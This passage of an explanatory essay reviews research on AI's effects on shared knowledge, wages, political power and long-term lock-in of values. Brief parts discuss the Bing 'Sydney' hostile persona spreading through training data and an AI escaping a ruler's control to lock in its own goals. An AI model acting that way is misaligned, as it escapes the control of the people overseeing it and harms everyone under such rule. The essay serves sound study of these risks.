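The kinds of questions changed too. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used AI to sort 54,600 questions about the programming language Python by difficulty. Basic questions fell from about 33 percent of the total before ChatGPT to 6.7 percent three years later, while advanced questions rose from 15 to 53.8 percent. Easy questions on popular topics, where AI has the most examples to learn from, declined most.

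Han and colleagues conclude that complex knowledge persists, but the share of advanced questions can rise while their number falls if the total is falling fast enough. Stack Overflow lost about 80 percent of its monthly questions during 2025. Even if the advanced share had tripled that year, people would have asked fewer advanced questions at the end than at the start.

The amount of knowledge the world lost is harder to estimate. A thousandth explanation of how to sort a list adds almost nothing to what people know. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites research showing that mainly newer users left while experienced contributors stayed active, which fits Robbins's argument. But some of those newer users would have become experienced contributors.

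Other sites provide weaker evidence or point the other way:

- Questions on Ethereum Stack Exchange, a similar site for programmers who work with the Ethereum cryptocurrency, fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, according to *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026). But cryptocurrency prices also slumped in 2022 and 2023, and an earlier slump had already cut questions by 64 percent.
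- Wikipedia articles that resemble ChatGPT's answers lost readers relative to other articles after its release. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) calls its evidence of fewer edits "suggestive, though inconclusive". Acemoglu and Ozdaglar helped write that study, yet their paper on knowledge collapse cites it more confidently, as a sign that people are writing less.
- *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) finds a slight fall in views of some scientific categories since 2024. Fewer readers could eventually mean fewer editors, but *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026) describes the effects on participation so far as mixed, partly because language models make it easier for newcomers to start editing.

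The strongest contrary evidence comes from Reddit, a collection of discussion forums. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, compared 26 forums where people ask for practical advice, for example on law or personal finance, with 90 forums about hobbies such as knitting. Posts to the advice forums rose by an estimated 5.1 percent relative to the hobby forums, and the results rule out a fall of more than 3.4 percent. There were too few AI-written posts to hide a decline of 8 percent, the size that an earlier Reddit study had reported.

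Ibrahim and Zaki also repeated their analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed and found apparent effects as large as the published ones, because different kinds of forum were already growing at different rates. This is a good reason to distrust the exact figure of 25 percent for Stack Overflow. But it doesn't explain an 80 percent fall in a single year. And the main Reddit comparison covers only ChatGPT's first six months, when few people relied on it. Programming is also unusually easy to hand over to AI, because a programmer can run the code and see at once whether it works.

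Some of the missing discussion may have moved to places that researchers can't see, such as company documents and private chats with AI. If so, people may still be working through problems, but others can't learn from the results, except for AI companies, at least where they train on users' conversations. Researchers would need access to those records to find out how much learning has stopped and how much has continued in private.

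### Do people learn less with AI?

The results of the AI tutor trials described earlier ranged from a clear gain in Sierra Leone to lower grades at a university. AI can therefore help or harm learning, and the effect probably depends a lot on whether students use it to practise or to avoid practising.

Kallel and El Louadi describe a 2025 laboratory experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues in which some people wrote essays with a language model and others wrote unaided. Those who used the model showed less connectivity between brain regions, and most could not quote from the essays they had just written. When they later had to write without AI, they did worse than people who had never used it. The experiment was small and short, and neuroscientists disagree about whether lower connectivity means worse thinking, so it is weak evidence of lasting harm.

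Studies of office work are more favorable to AI. Customer-service agents with an AI assistant solved problems faster, and the least experienced gained the most. The assistant may have taught beginners what experts know, or it may have done part of the job for them. Taking it away for a week and comparing these agents with colleagues who never had it would help show which.

None of these experiments tests the whole argument, because they measure what individuals learn and produce, while the model is about what people add to shared knowledge. A programmer could become less skilled but share more than before, or the reverse. A study of a software company by He and colleagues comes a little closer to testing the argument. As AI took over more of the reviewing there, human reviewers commented on a much smaller share of code changes. Experienced programmers teach others partly through such comments,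 although some of the lost ones were surely trivial.

Kallel and El Louadi propose measuring the response that matters most in the model by following teams that receive AI assistants at different times and counting what each team contributes to shared code and documentation. If the model is right, contributions should fall most where people learn only to get a task done, and least where a profession requires learning. Eventually, the AI's advice should get worse in the fields where people stopped contributing. This last prediction is the most distinctive, and there is no sign of it yet.

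### Less accurate advice or better sharing

One remedy that Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar consider is to make AI advice deliberately less accurate. If general knowledge has already fallen too far, a regulator would first suspend all personal AI advice, so that people have to learn again, and then allow it back with a permanent limit on its accuracy.

In the example, limiting precision to 0.5 from the start prevents the long-run collapse and gives a long-run payoff of 0.70, but the first cohort gets 0.74 instead of the 0.87 it would get from AI at full strength. If the regulator waits until the fourth cohort and then suspends AI, that cohort's learning raises the stock of general knowledge from 1.2 to 2.9, but its own payoff is 0.50 instead of 0.66. Voters are unlikely to welcome a policy that makes them worse off to benefit people who come later.

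The policy would also be hard to enforce. Kallel and El Louadi point out that no company wants to make its product worse, that accuracy is difficult to define, and that users could turn to systems from countries with no limit. In medicine, making advice less accurate to preserve knowledge for future patients could also kill patients today. Rules for single professions seem more realistic. A medical school, for instance, could require students to record their own diagnosis before they see the AI's, which would keep them practicing without making anyone's advice worse.

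The other remedy is to share what people learn more effectively, through forums, professional networks and open archives. In the model this always makes people better off, so it carries much less risk than limiting AI accuracy. It may not be enough by itself, because sharing multiplies what people contribute and so helps little once they have almost stopped contributing. The AI accuracy that a community can tolerate grows only with the logarithm of the size of its pool. In the example with α at 1.2 and AI at a precision of 2, a tenfold increase in λG·I still ends in collapse, while a hundredfold increase leads to a payoff of 0.79.

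Paying some people to produce and check general knowledge avoids that problem, because their effort doesn't depend on whether AI has answered their own questions. Robbins suggests jobs in which senior doctors, lawyers and engineers audit what AI systems tell people and turn the errors they find into new standards. Fetzer, in *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, argues that markets reward private prediction and underprovide shared knowledge. He wants public institutions that reward people for verifying claims. If the example is even roughly right about the value of a small contribution, such jobs would cost little compared with the value of the knowledge they protect.

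### One AI system or many

Better sharing usually needs a way to combine what people know, and AI is an obvious candidate. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines when using AI this way helps. In the paper's model, each person starts with one imperfect piece of evidence and repeatedly adjusts their belief towards those of the people they listen to. An AI system learns from these beliefs and feeds a weighted average back to everyone. The outcome is good if the belief people finally agree on is close to the average of all the original evidence.

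Suppose a large group and a small group each listen mostly to their own members. The large group's evidence already counts for too much. If an AI system is retrained quickly, it picks up this distortion and passes it back to the public, whose beliefs become the next training data. Acemoglu, Lin and their co-authors prove that above a certain speed of retraining, essentially no fixed way of weighting the two groups improves accuracy under all the conditions they consider, which differ in how separate the groups are and how much each relies on AI. When retraining is slower, some weightings improve accuracy under all of these conditions.

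The large group can dominate the training data to the point where AI always does harm. If the large group has two thirds of the population and both groups rely on AI equally, AI makes the final consensus less accurate whenever more than 80 percent of the training weight falls on the large group. Giving the small group extra weight does not reliably fix this. When people rely only lightly on AI, the extra weight helps if the two groups are moderately separate but does harm if they mix freely or hardly talk.

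The paper then compares one global AI system with several local ones, each of which learns about a single topic from people with first-hand evidence on it. Local systems improve accuracy on every topic compared with having no AI. Replacing them with one global system reduces accuracy on at least one topic, because the global system uses the same weights for everything. The weights that suit a question about fishing in a coastal town will not suit one about hospitals in the capital.

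Much of the local systems' advantage comes from the assumption that they learn only from well-informed people. A global system could avoid the problem by giving fishermen more weight on fishing and nurses more weight on hospitals. A large language model that looks up specialist sources already does something like this. The result therefore supports maintaining specialist sources, and letting them shape what AI says about their subjects, more than it supports breaking up large AI systems.

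## Who receives the gains and who keeps bargaining power

AI could leave human knowledge intact and make a country much richer while most of its people gain nothing. Suppose output triples from 100 to 300, but the share of total income paid to workers (labour's share) falls from 60 to 20 percent. Workers still earn 60 in total, while the income of those who own machines, land and companies rises from 40 to 240.

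*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reports that labour's share of income in the United States has stayed around 60 percent for over a century. The share has slipped recently, and *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) cites research that puts it at its lowest level since the Great Depression. Every fall so far has been much smaller than the one in the example.

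Work also gives people bargaining power. Employees can strike, and a government that relies on taxes on wages needs people to have jobs. So a fall in labour's share of income could reduce people's political influence as well as their earnings.

### What decides labour's share

Most spending goes to the weak links, the tasks that remain scarce, so if machines make everything abundant except nursing, nurses will be very well paid. This is the main economic reason to hope that tasks only people can do will keep wages high. But that outcome depends on where displaced workers go and on what else is scarce.

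The table extends Jones and Tonetti's example in which AI perfects half of all labour, again with σ = 0.3. "Other capital" means the buildings, vehicles and equipment that the remaining workers need.

| | GDP | Labour's share | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 67% | 67 |
| AI perfects half of labour, and displaced workers find no other work | 119 | 50% | 60 |
| Displaced workers all move into the remaining human jobs | 148 | 17% | 25 |
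| They move, and other capital doubles as well | 238 | 50% | 119 |

If displaced workers find no other work, those who keep their jobs earn almost 80 percent more, because their work is scarce. Total pay still falls, since half the workforce earns nothing. If the displaced workers retrain, the country has twice as many nurses and electricians but no more hospitals or vans. Hospitals and vans become scarce, and their owners take 83 percent of income. Once investment catches up, everyone's pay is nearly 80 percent higher than before AI.

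The bad third case might only be temporary, because scarce capital earns high returns, which would give investors good reason to build more. How long it lasts would depend on how fast a country can build. The example also assumes that people keep doing half of the work they do now. If AI and robots could do all human work more cheaply, nothing in the table would protect wages.

Wages could also rise for years before they fall. Kulveit and his co-authors, drawing on simulations by the economists Korinek and Suh, describe a path in which wages grow at first, then collapse before machines have taken over every task. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) cites another of these simulations, in which some human tasks never disappear and wages fall sharply but later recover. Rising wages in the early years of automation are therefore weak evidence about where wages will end up.

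Drago and Laine also quote the researcher Matthew Barnett, who sees a roughly one in three chance that wages will crash below subsistence before 2045, though he calls this estimate a guess.

### How long British workers waited

Britain's industrial revolution is the usual example of gains that reached workers late. According to figures Carvalho cites, the share of British men working in agriculture fell from 61 to 29 percent between 1700 and 1840, while the share in industry rose from 19 to 47 percent. Historians still disagree about how soon these men became better off.

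The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that output per worker rose 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages, which are adjusted for prices, rose only 12 percent. He calls this period "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of Manchester's workers in the 1840s. Allen relies on Charles Feinstein's wage figures, but Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson had earlier concluded that workers' real wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. Much of the dispute is about the cost of living, because nobody at the time kept a reliable record of what working families paid for rent, clothes and food.

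Even on Allen's figures, wages eventually caught up. His explanation resembles the last two rows of the table: capital was scarce, so its owners took most of the gains, but they reinvested their profits until there was enough capital to raise wages. Acemoglu and the economist Simon Johnson emphasise power more. As Carvalho summarises their argument, new technology raises wages when workers can bargain and strike, and when it makes workers more useful instead of replacing them.

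Allen's account is more comforting for an age of AI, because capital can accumulate without any political victory. But on both accounts wages recovered because factories needed workers, and a fully automated economy may not need them. If the pessimists are right about the figures, a child who entered a mill in 1790 could have worked a whole lifetime without receiving much of the gain.

### What has happened to jobs so far

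The most detailed evidence on AI and American jobs comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tracked 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month, at the same set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could do or speed up. They found no widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment at these firms rose about 6 percent overall and about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

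Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10 percent in the other three fifths. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. A year earlier the gap was 15 percent. Older workers showed no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and the declines were largest in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks themselves.

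Young workers can widen this gap by switching from exposed jobs to other jobs, so it doesn't mean that 19 percent of them lost their jobs. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs. If ten switch out of exposed jobs, those jobs have 90 young workers and the others have 110, a gap of 18 percent, although everyone still has a job. At ADP's firms, total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by only about 2 percent, though it grew in every older group.

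The gap is therefore compatible with Wu's finding that graduate unemployment has not spiked. Unemployment figures count only people who have no job and are looking for one, so they exclude both someone who trained as a programmer and now serves coffee and someone who has stopped looking.

Whether AI caused the gap is harder to establish. Brookings describes several prominent studies that, like this one, compare employment trends with how exposed each occupation is to AI. This approach can detect a change quickly, but anything else that affected the same occupations in the same years would produce the same pattern. Economists at Google blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). Lambert and Schindler point to remote work. People can do many of the exposed jobs from home, and firms may avoid hiring beginners they would have to train remotely.

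Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested both explanations, using Lambert and Schindler's own data for remote work, and the gap persisted. It also kept widening long after interest rates peaked. But they call their results descriptive and report several reasons for caution. Exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged around the time of the pandemic, although they had roughly returned to their earlier relationship by November 2022. The gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. It also shrinks when they adjust for education, which may mean that graduates are struggling for some unrelated reason or that AI is replacing the kind of knowledge that universities teach.

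According to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. This timing makes AI a less convincing explanation for the whole decline, since ChatGPT came out only that November and few firms used AI at first.

A trial that introduced AI in randomly chosen offices, like the one suggested earlier for productivity, would give a more convincing answer if it also counted how many beginners each office hired.

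### Why governments and firms have needed people

Governments have served their citizens partly because they needed them to work, pay taxes and fight wars. That need gave governments reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Firms also needed people, as staff and customers. This dependence protects people even when those in power care little about them.

Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence as institutions come to need people less. Kulveit and colleagues argue that it could happen even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks, as the people and firms that hand over the most work to AI get ahead of those that don't.

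Consumers account for about 70 percent of spending in the American economy, and they get most of their money from work. If their wages disappear, firms have less reason to make what consumers want. Firms whose managers insist on checking every decision may also lose to firms that let AI decide. People could still live comfortably on investments or state payments while having little say over what the economy produces. In a worse case, AI companies outbid them for land and energy, and they struggle to afford necessities even though the economy is very rich.

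Cultural ideas and practices have always needed people to spread them, which has limited how destructive they can be. A community that adopted a ruinous practice tended to fail, and the practice disappeared with it. If AI systems write and pass on most ideas, a harmful idea could keep spreading after it has ruined the people who believed it.

Kulveit and his co-authors give a small early example of behavior that spread because AI systems could easily copy it, even though it was of no particular use to anyone. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes slipped into a moody, hostile character that called itself Sydney. Users shared their conversations with Sydney, and those conversations entered the training data of later models. The character did little damage, but even models from other companies could then imitate it after a few lines of prompting.

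A government that taxes AI profits has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. It may also need fewer police officers and soldiers, who can refuse to fire on their fellow citizens. AI surveillance could let officials stop a protest before it starts. If AI drafts and interprets the laws, citizens may need another AI to find out what their rights are.

When people lose bargaining power in one area, they lose it faster in others. A company that replaces its workers has more money for lobbying and advertising, which it can use to weaken limits on further replacement. The tobacco industry spent decades influencing politicians and public opinion this way. Some remedies move the problem elsewhere. If the government pays everyone an income from taxes on AI, people escape poverty but depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. If officials police AI propaganda, they gain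 power over what citizens hear. Giving voters more direct control over the government limits that power, but it also gives others more reason to manipulate voters.

This argument explains well how people could lose influence without anyone intending it. It is less convincing about how much of people's protection has come from being needed. The American government pays large pensions to retired people, most of whom do not work or fight, and Carvalho treats ending those pensions as politically impossible. Their votes seem to protect them well. But pensioners also paid in for decades, have children who work, and live in a country whose police and soldiers are human. There is no example of votes protecting an entire population whose work nobody needed.

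Kulveit and his co-authors suggest ways to check whether people are losing influence. Statisticians could measure AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and other capital. Researchers could count how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, or track whether laws are becoming too complicated for people to follow. These measures could also show that the argument is wrong, so they would be useful even to someone who doubts it.

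### The comparison with oil states

Drago and Laine make a related argument about an "intelligence curse". They start from the resource curse, the idea that countries rich in oil or minerals tend to do worse in the long run. The economist Paul Krugman calls it a "familiar though controversial proposition". One explanation is that rulers who get their income from oil don't need a productive population to tax, so they neglect schools and ordinary people's living standards. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that get their income from AI to have the same incentives.

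*The Intelligence Curse*, published in April 2025, predicts that firms will first stop hiring juniors, then lay off the ones they have, and then replace managers, until some companies have no human employees. The fall in hiring of young people at firms that use ADP's payroll services resembles the first step. But firms often cut hiring before they lay anyone off, whatever the cause, so this is weak evidence that the later steps will follow.

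Drago and Laine also expect social mobility to end. Today an investor with a billion dollars has to find a brilliant engineer and persuade her to join. If AI can match her, the investor can buy as many copies of the AI as the budget allows. Poor but talented people would then lose their main way to move up, and whoever was rich when AI arrived would stay ahead.

History gives some reason to doubt that old wealth would be so secure. Kulveit and his co-authors cite England's landed aristocrats, who were rich when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. But those entrepreneurs rose through their own talent, and Drago and Laine think AI will eventually make human talent worth very little.

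Drago and Laine mostly fear that governments and owners will stop needing everyone else. Kulveit and his co-authors fear that even the owners may lose control, because AI-run firms will move too fast for them to supervise. Giving every citizen shares in AI companies would help a great deal if owners stay in control, but might do little if shareholders no longer decide anything.

### Carvalho's scenario of extreme concentration

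Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, describes a worst case, which he calls a tail risk. In this scenario, governments want economic growth and fear falling behind China, so they exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and copyright, help finance them, and guard their secrets. The companies use these advantages to buy power suppliers, chipmakers and other businesses.

Customers who depend on an AI company become easy to exploit. Once an accounting firm has dismissed its accountants and rebuilt its work around one AI system, the supplier can raise its price enough to take most of the firm's profit. The same dependence gives AI companies power over foreign governments. If a country's businesses all run on American AI, cutting off access would have much the same effect as a general strike.

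This part of the scenario requires the best AI to stay expensive and hard to copy. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a freely available model that performed nearly as well as the leading American systems at much lower cost. Carvalho thinks this made extreme concentration less likely, though he warns that profits could still go to a few companies that build applications on cheap models. That happened with the internet, where Google and Amazon gained far more power than the firms that supplied the equipment.

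Carvalho also describes a way for the rich to stop needing other people even if AI is cheap. Today, a family that owns a car factory has to employ workers, sell cars and pay taxes. With good enough robots, it could convert the factory to make robots that grow its food and build its houses. It would sell nothing, so there would be no sales or profits to tax, and GDP would fall while the family lived in luxury. Feudal lords treated peasants harshly but needed them to bring in the harvest. In his extreme case, the owners need nobody, and a small group could rule permanently.

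The self-sufficient family is the least plausible part. It would still want medicines, computer chips and metals that others can produce more cheaply, so it would lose a lot by giving up trade. Even if the rich traded only among themselves, as Carvalho suggests they might, a government could still tax the family's land and factory, since neither can be hidden or moved abroad. The family would escape that tax only if the government had become too weak to collect it or no longer wanted to.

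### What would keep power with citizens

Norway found large amounts of oil in 1969 and is still a rich democracy, which makes it the obvious objection to the intelligence curse. Drago and Laine accept the example and describe their best case as a richer, more unequal and more static Norway. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and the state saved much of the money in a public fund. A country that wants to repeat Norway's success with AI would need trustworthy institutions and a public claim on the profits before they become large.

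Even then the comparison is imperfect, because oil never replaced Norway's teachers or soldiers, and most adults there still work and pay tax. So Norway is good evidence that a democracy can handle a huge windfall, but little evidence of how a democracy would fare if it didn't need its citizens' work. The oil was also in Norwegian waters, where the government could tax it. A country whose workers lose their jobs to foreign AI may have very little to tax, because the AI company can register its patents in a tax haven and charge its local branch so much for using them that the branch reports hardly any profit.

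Voters in a country that does have the profits could tax them. In the opening example, owners receive 240 after output triples. A 25 percent tax on that would raise 60, as much as all wages combined. A 50 percent tax would raise 120. If that were paid out as transfers, wages and transfers together would again make up 60 percent of output, and owners would still keep three times their original income.

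Money is therefore not the main obstacle to sharing the gains in the long run. Drago and Laine doubt that a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would arrive soon enough, because governments are already deep in debt and growth fast enough to pay for it may not come until there are general-purpose robots. They also cite *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality, for the claim that only war, revolution, state collapse or plague has ever greatly reduced inequality. An economy that triples in size could be an exception, since sharing the gains wouldn't require making anyone poorer.

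Taxation can work only if elections still decide policy and owners cannot move their profits elsewhere. Carvalho points to France, where a steep rise in top tax rates in 2013 drove high earners abroad and raised little money before the government abandoned it. Large countries could do better by agreeing on a minimum rate, but each would be tempted to undercut the others.

Public ownership avoids some of these problems. A national fund that owned half of all capital in the example would receive the same 120 without depending on a yearly vote on taxes. It would need to buy its shares before their price reflected the expected profits from AI. Politicians could misuse such a fund, and if citizens held the shares themselves, they might sell them when they needed cash. To protect citizens' influence as well as their incomes, the shares would have to carry real votes on what the companies do.

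Carvalho puts more weight on competition law. American regulators now mostly ask whether a merger would harm consumers, but he wants them to ask how much of the economy one person or company would control. In his example, an investor buys 51 percent of a $100 billion company, which buys 51 percent of ten smaller companies, each of which does the same. The investor ends up controlling businesses worth $300 billion with a real stake of about $90 billion. A regulator who checked only prices and market shares in each industry could miss this. Carvalho also proposes choosing some legislators by lot, which would make it harder for companies to pick and fund their allies in advance. He wants countries outside the United States to develop their own AI systems.

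Kulveit and colleagues would add rules that require human oversight of important decisions and limit what AI systems can own. They expect such rules to help only temporarily, at best, because firms would have strong reasons to evade them and countries without such rules might grow faster.

AI may also strengthen citizens. A tenant could use it to fight an eviction without paying a lawyer, and a small union could analyse an employer's accounts as well as the employer's own advisers do. Kulveit and his co-authors suggest AI delegates that bargain on people's behalf. This would work only if ordinary people had systems about as good as those of governments and large firms, and if those systems served their users even when this went against the interests of the companies that built them. Citizens would also need courts or elections in which a better argument can change the result.

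Without those, the stronger side may get stronger. Research that Carvalho cites finds that local governments in China respond to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and that these purchases reduce unrest. Evidence from an authoritarian state shows how a government may choose to use the technology when nothing restrains it, but it is a poor guide to how the technology would work under independent courts.

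Most of these protections would be easier for citizens to win while governments and employers still need their work, because a strike puts pressure only on those who need the strikers' labor.

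## How beliefs, values and institutions could become impossible to correct

A ruler who no longer needs citizens to work still needs people to command the army and collect taxes, and eventually needs a successor. Many bad governments have ended because soldiers changed sides or the ruler died. Lock-in by enforcement could happen if AI took over those jobs as well, because a government and its mistakes might then last far longer than any government has so far.

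Lock-in could also happen without anyone choosing it. If people and AI systems keep learning from each other, a false belief might spread and become so entrenched that contrary evidence no longer changes anyone's mind. Researchers can already look for signs of this feedback, whereas the argument that lock-in could be enforced depends on technology that does not exist yet.

### Enforcers that never age

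*AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) makes the best-known argument that enforcement could last. It argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can, would make it technically possible to preserve detailed goals perfectly and to build institutions that pursue those goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. This claim leaves open whether anyone would do so.

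Storing the goals is the easier part. Suppose each copy of a computer file has a 1 in 1,000 chance of damage in a year. If a regime keeps three copies, compares them every year and replaces any copy that differs from the other two, it loses the file only if at least two copies fail in the same year, a chance of about 3 in a million. With five copies, at least three would have to fail, and the chance falls to about 1 in 100 million.

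But people can change what a text means without changing the text. In 1896 the US Supreme Court read the Fourteenth Amendment as allowing racial segregation, and in 1954 it read the same words as forbidding segregation in public schools. Storing a whole AI system preserves the interpreter along with the text. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) suggests that a regime could take a snapshot of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. A human guard may grow old or take a bribe, but each fresh copy would start out exactly as loyal as the original.

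Keeping such enforcers competent is the harder part. A system frozen in 2035 would have no information about weapons invented in 2135, so the regime would have to let it keep learning, and learning might change its goals. The regime could test each updated version against the old one before trusting it with the army, but nobody knows how well such tests would work. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that there is no widely agreed way to align advanced AI, meaning to make it reliably pursue the goals its builders intend. A dictator who can't align his AI can't lock in his own values, although a system that escaped his control might lock in its own.

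### How a lead could become permanent

Enforcement also requires a group that is strong enough to impose its values. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe several technologies that could help such a group stay in power:

- AI surveillance and reliable lie detectors could expose disloyal officials before they act. The same tools could stop a bioterrorist or a coup, so even a free society might want them.
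- Countries could bind their automated armies to a treaty that enforces itself indefinitely, even if every party comes to regret it.
- Advances in neuroscience could let religious believers make it much harder for themselves to lose their faith, and then do the same to their children.

A single world government would have no foreign rivals of the kind that have brought down many regimes. It might arise if one country outgrew all the others, or if countries agreed to form one to manage dangerous technology.

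MacAskill and Moorhouse use a toy calculation to show how one country could pull so far ahead. Two economies follow the same path, with output equal to e^(t²), but one is one period ahead. After one period the leader's economy is about 20 times the size of the other, and after two periods about 150 times. The ratio grows only because growth accelerates. If both economies grew at a constant rate, with output equal to e^t, the leader would stay about 2.7 times as large forever. In the slow calibration of Jones and Tonetti's model, growth barely accelerates, so a small lead would stay small for decades.

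Fast change also leaves less time to get lasting decisions right. If the technological progress of the past century had taken a decade, and politics had sped up with it, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Anyone writing a constitution for the world might have to work at a similar pace, and their first draft could stay in force for centuries.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill estimates that the variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, meaning that events before 2100 would settle a substantial part of how well the long-term future goes. He attributes most of that fall to things other than human extinction or AI taking control. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* lists possible causes, including the settlement of space and the first immortal beings, though he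 is not very confident that these events will happen.

Others who take lock-in seriously have also expressed doubts. Holden Karnofsky argues that this could be the most important century in history, but his Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”* lists lock-in among the weakest parts of his case and calls his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". It links to informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel, who also co-wrote *AGI and lock-in* with two others. The case for very long lock-in therefore rests on the work of a few people who have influenced one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

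### The arithmetic of persistence

A regime can last a very long time without being invincible. If the chance of overthrow is the same every year, p, half of such regimes will have fallen after ln 2 / −ln(1 − p) years.

| Yearly chance of overthrow | Half have fallen after | Share that last 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 years | Practically none |
| 1% | 69 years | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 690 years | 37% |
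| 0.01% | 6,900 years | 90% |

If a regime's yearly risk of ending falls tenfold, it will last about ten times as long on average. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, its yearly risk would have to be below about 1 in 1.4 million.

That is a demanding standard, because the regime has to deal with every serious threat. Suppose a regime has a 1 percent chance of falling each year, split equally among five threats: disputed successions, coups, popular revolts, foreign conquest and natural disasters. If AI eliminated the first three, the remaining risk would be 0.4 percent a year, and half of such regimes would still fall within about 170 years. Rule of that length would be terrible for the people living under it, but it is far less than a million years.

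When the risk that a regime will end is uncertain, it is more likely to last a very long time than the average risk suggests. Suppose AI-run regimes are equally likely to have a 1 percent or a 0.01 percent risk of ending each year. The average is about 0.5 percent, and a regime with exactly that risk would have less than a 1 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years. But the chance is about 45 percent once both possibilities are counted, because a regime with the lower risk would have about a 90 percent chance of lasting that long. So even someone who thinks AI-enforced rule would probably be fragile should worry if there is a fair chance that it would be extremely durable.

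The yearly risk might fall as a regime perfects its surveillance, or rise as its frozen enforcers become out of date.

### How feedback can harden a false belief

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how a population might lock in its own beliefs without any regime imposing them, as AI systems learn those beliefs and feed them back to the same people.

The trouble comes from counting the same evidence twice. Suppose 100 people each slightly suspect that a food additive is harmful. A chatbot trained on their posts tells each of them that the additive is probably harmful. Each person takes this as independent confirmation and writes about the danger more confidently, and the next chatbot is trained on those posts. Everyone becomes more certain, although nobody has tested the additive.

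In the formal model, one AI system and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number. At every step each of them takes a new measurement, which contains some random error. The AI system gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI system's belief a weight of λ₂, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group is certain to miss the truth if:

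(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

The left side measures how much an increase in confidence is amplified each time it passes from people to the AI system and back. If everyone becomes one unit more confident, the AI system becomes (N − 1) × λ₁ units more confident, and each person who consults it then gains λ₂ times that amount. When the result is above 1, this gain is larger than the original increase. At 1.1, the weight of old evidence grows almost 14,000-fold over 100 round trips, while new measurements keep arriving at the same rate. The first few measurements therefore determine what everyone believes, and later ones hardly matter. The group's belief moved towards the truth in 15 simulated runs at 0.9, but settled on a false value in every one of 15 runs at 1.1.

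Qiu and colleagues call this condition relatively weak, because with 100 people it holds as soon as both weights exceed 0.1. But if the AI system gives each of 100 people a weight of 0.1, it becomes about ten times as confident as any of them. If it gave each person a weight of 0.01, it would be about as confident as the average person, and lock-in would happen only if people trusted it more than themselves. Some people may trust it that much, but this is a much stronger assumption.

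The proof also doesn't show how wrong the final belief will be. If a million people start with independent errors, their early average will be very close to the truth, and locking it in would do little harm. The danger is greater when early evidence misleads everyone in the same way, as the Sun's apparent motion across the sky once did. The model leaves out fact-checking and anything that AI systems learn without relying on human opinion. Qiu and colleagues say it is an open question how much these would counteract the loop.

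### What the evidence shows so far

In a test of the idea with something closer to real opinions, 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played people with views taken from a Reddit debating forum. One topic was whether people will remember the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg as a failure to her own ideals because she didn't retire after her second cancer diagnosis. In each round, another copy of the model summarised everyone's views and presented the summary as an expert's opinion, and the 100 then revised their views. The group began in two opposing camps, but after 200 rounds it had gathered tightly near one end of the scale. The same happened on the other three topics.

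This shows that the loop can produce agreement, but the experiment made agreement easy. The researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the expert and gave them no new facts about the world. Real people also differ from one another much more than copies of one language model do.

Records of real use are harder to interpret. WildChat contains 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year, through a website other than ChatGPT's own. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of concepts in these users' messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over the year in messages to GPT-4, as the hypothesis predicts, but rose in messages to the cheaper GPT-3.5.

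They also looked at the dates when a new version of a model replaced an old one. A sudden bend in the trend at such a date is more informative than a gradual change, because the mix of users and topics usually changes gradually. On their main measure, variety turned downwards at all three dates with enough data. They then measured variety in six ways among the 1 percent of users who used the models most. All six measures pointed to a decline after new versions arrived, but only two of the declines were too large to be easily explained by chance. They say the data partially support the hypothesis and that they aren't certain why the drops occurred.

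Even a clear drop in the variety of people's messages to ChatGPT would not by itself show that their beliefs had become less varied. Someone who used to ask about religion and politics and now asks only about politics may believe the same things as before.

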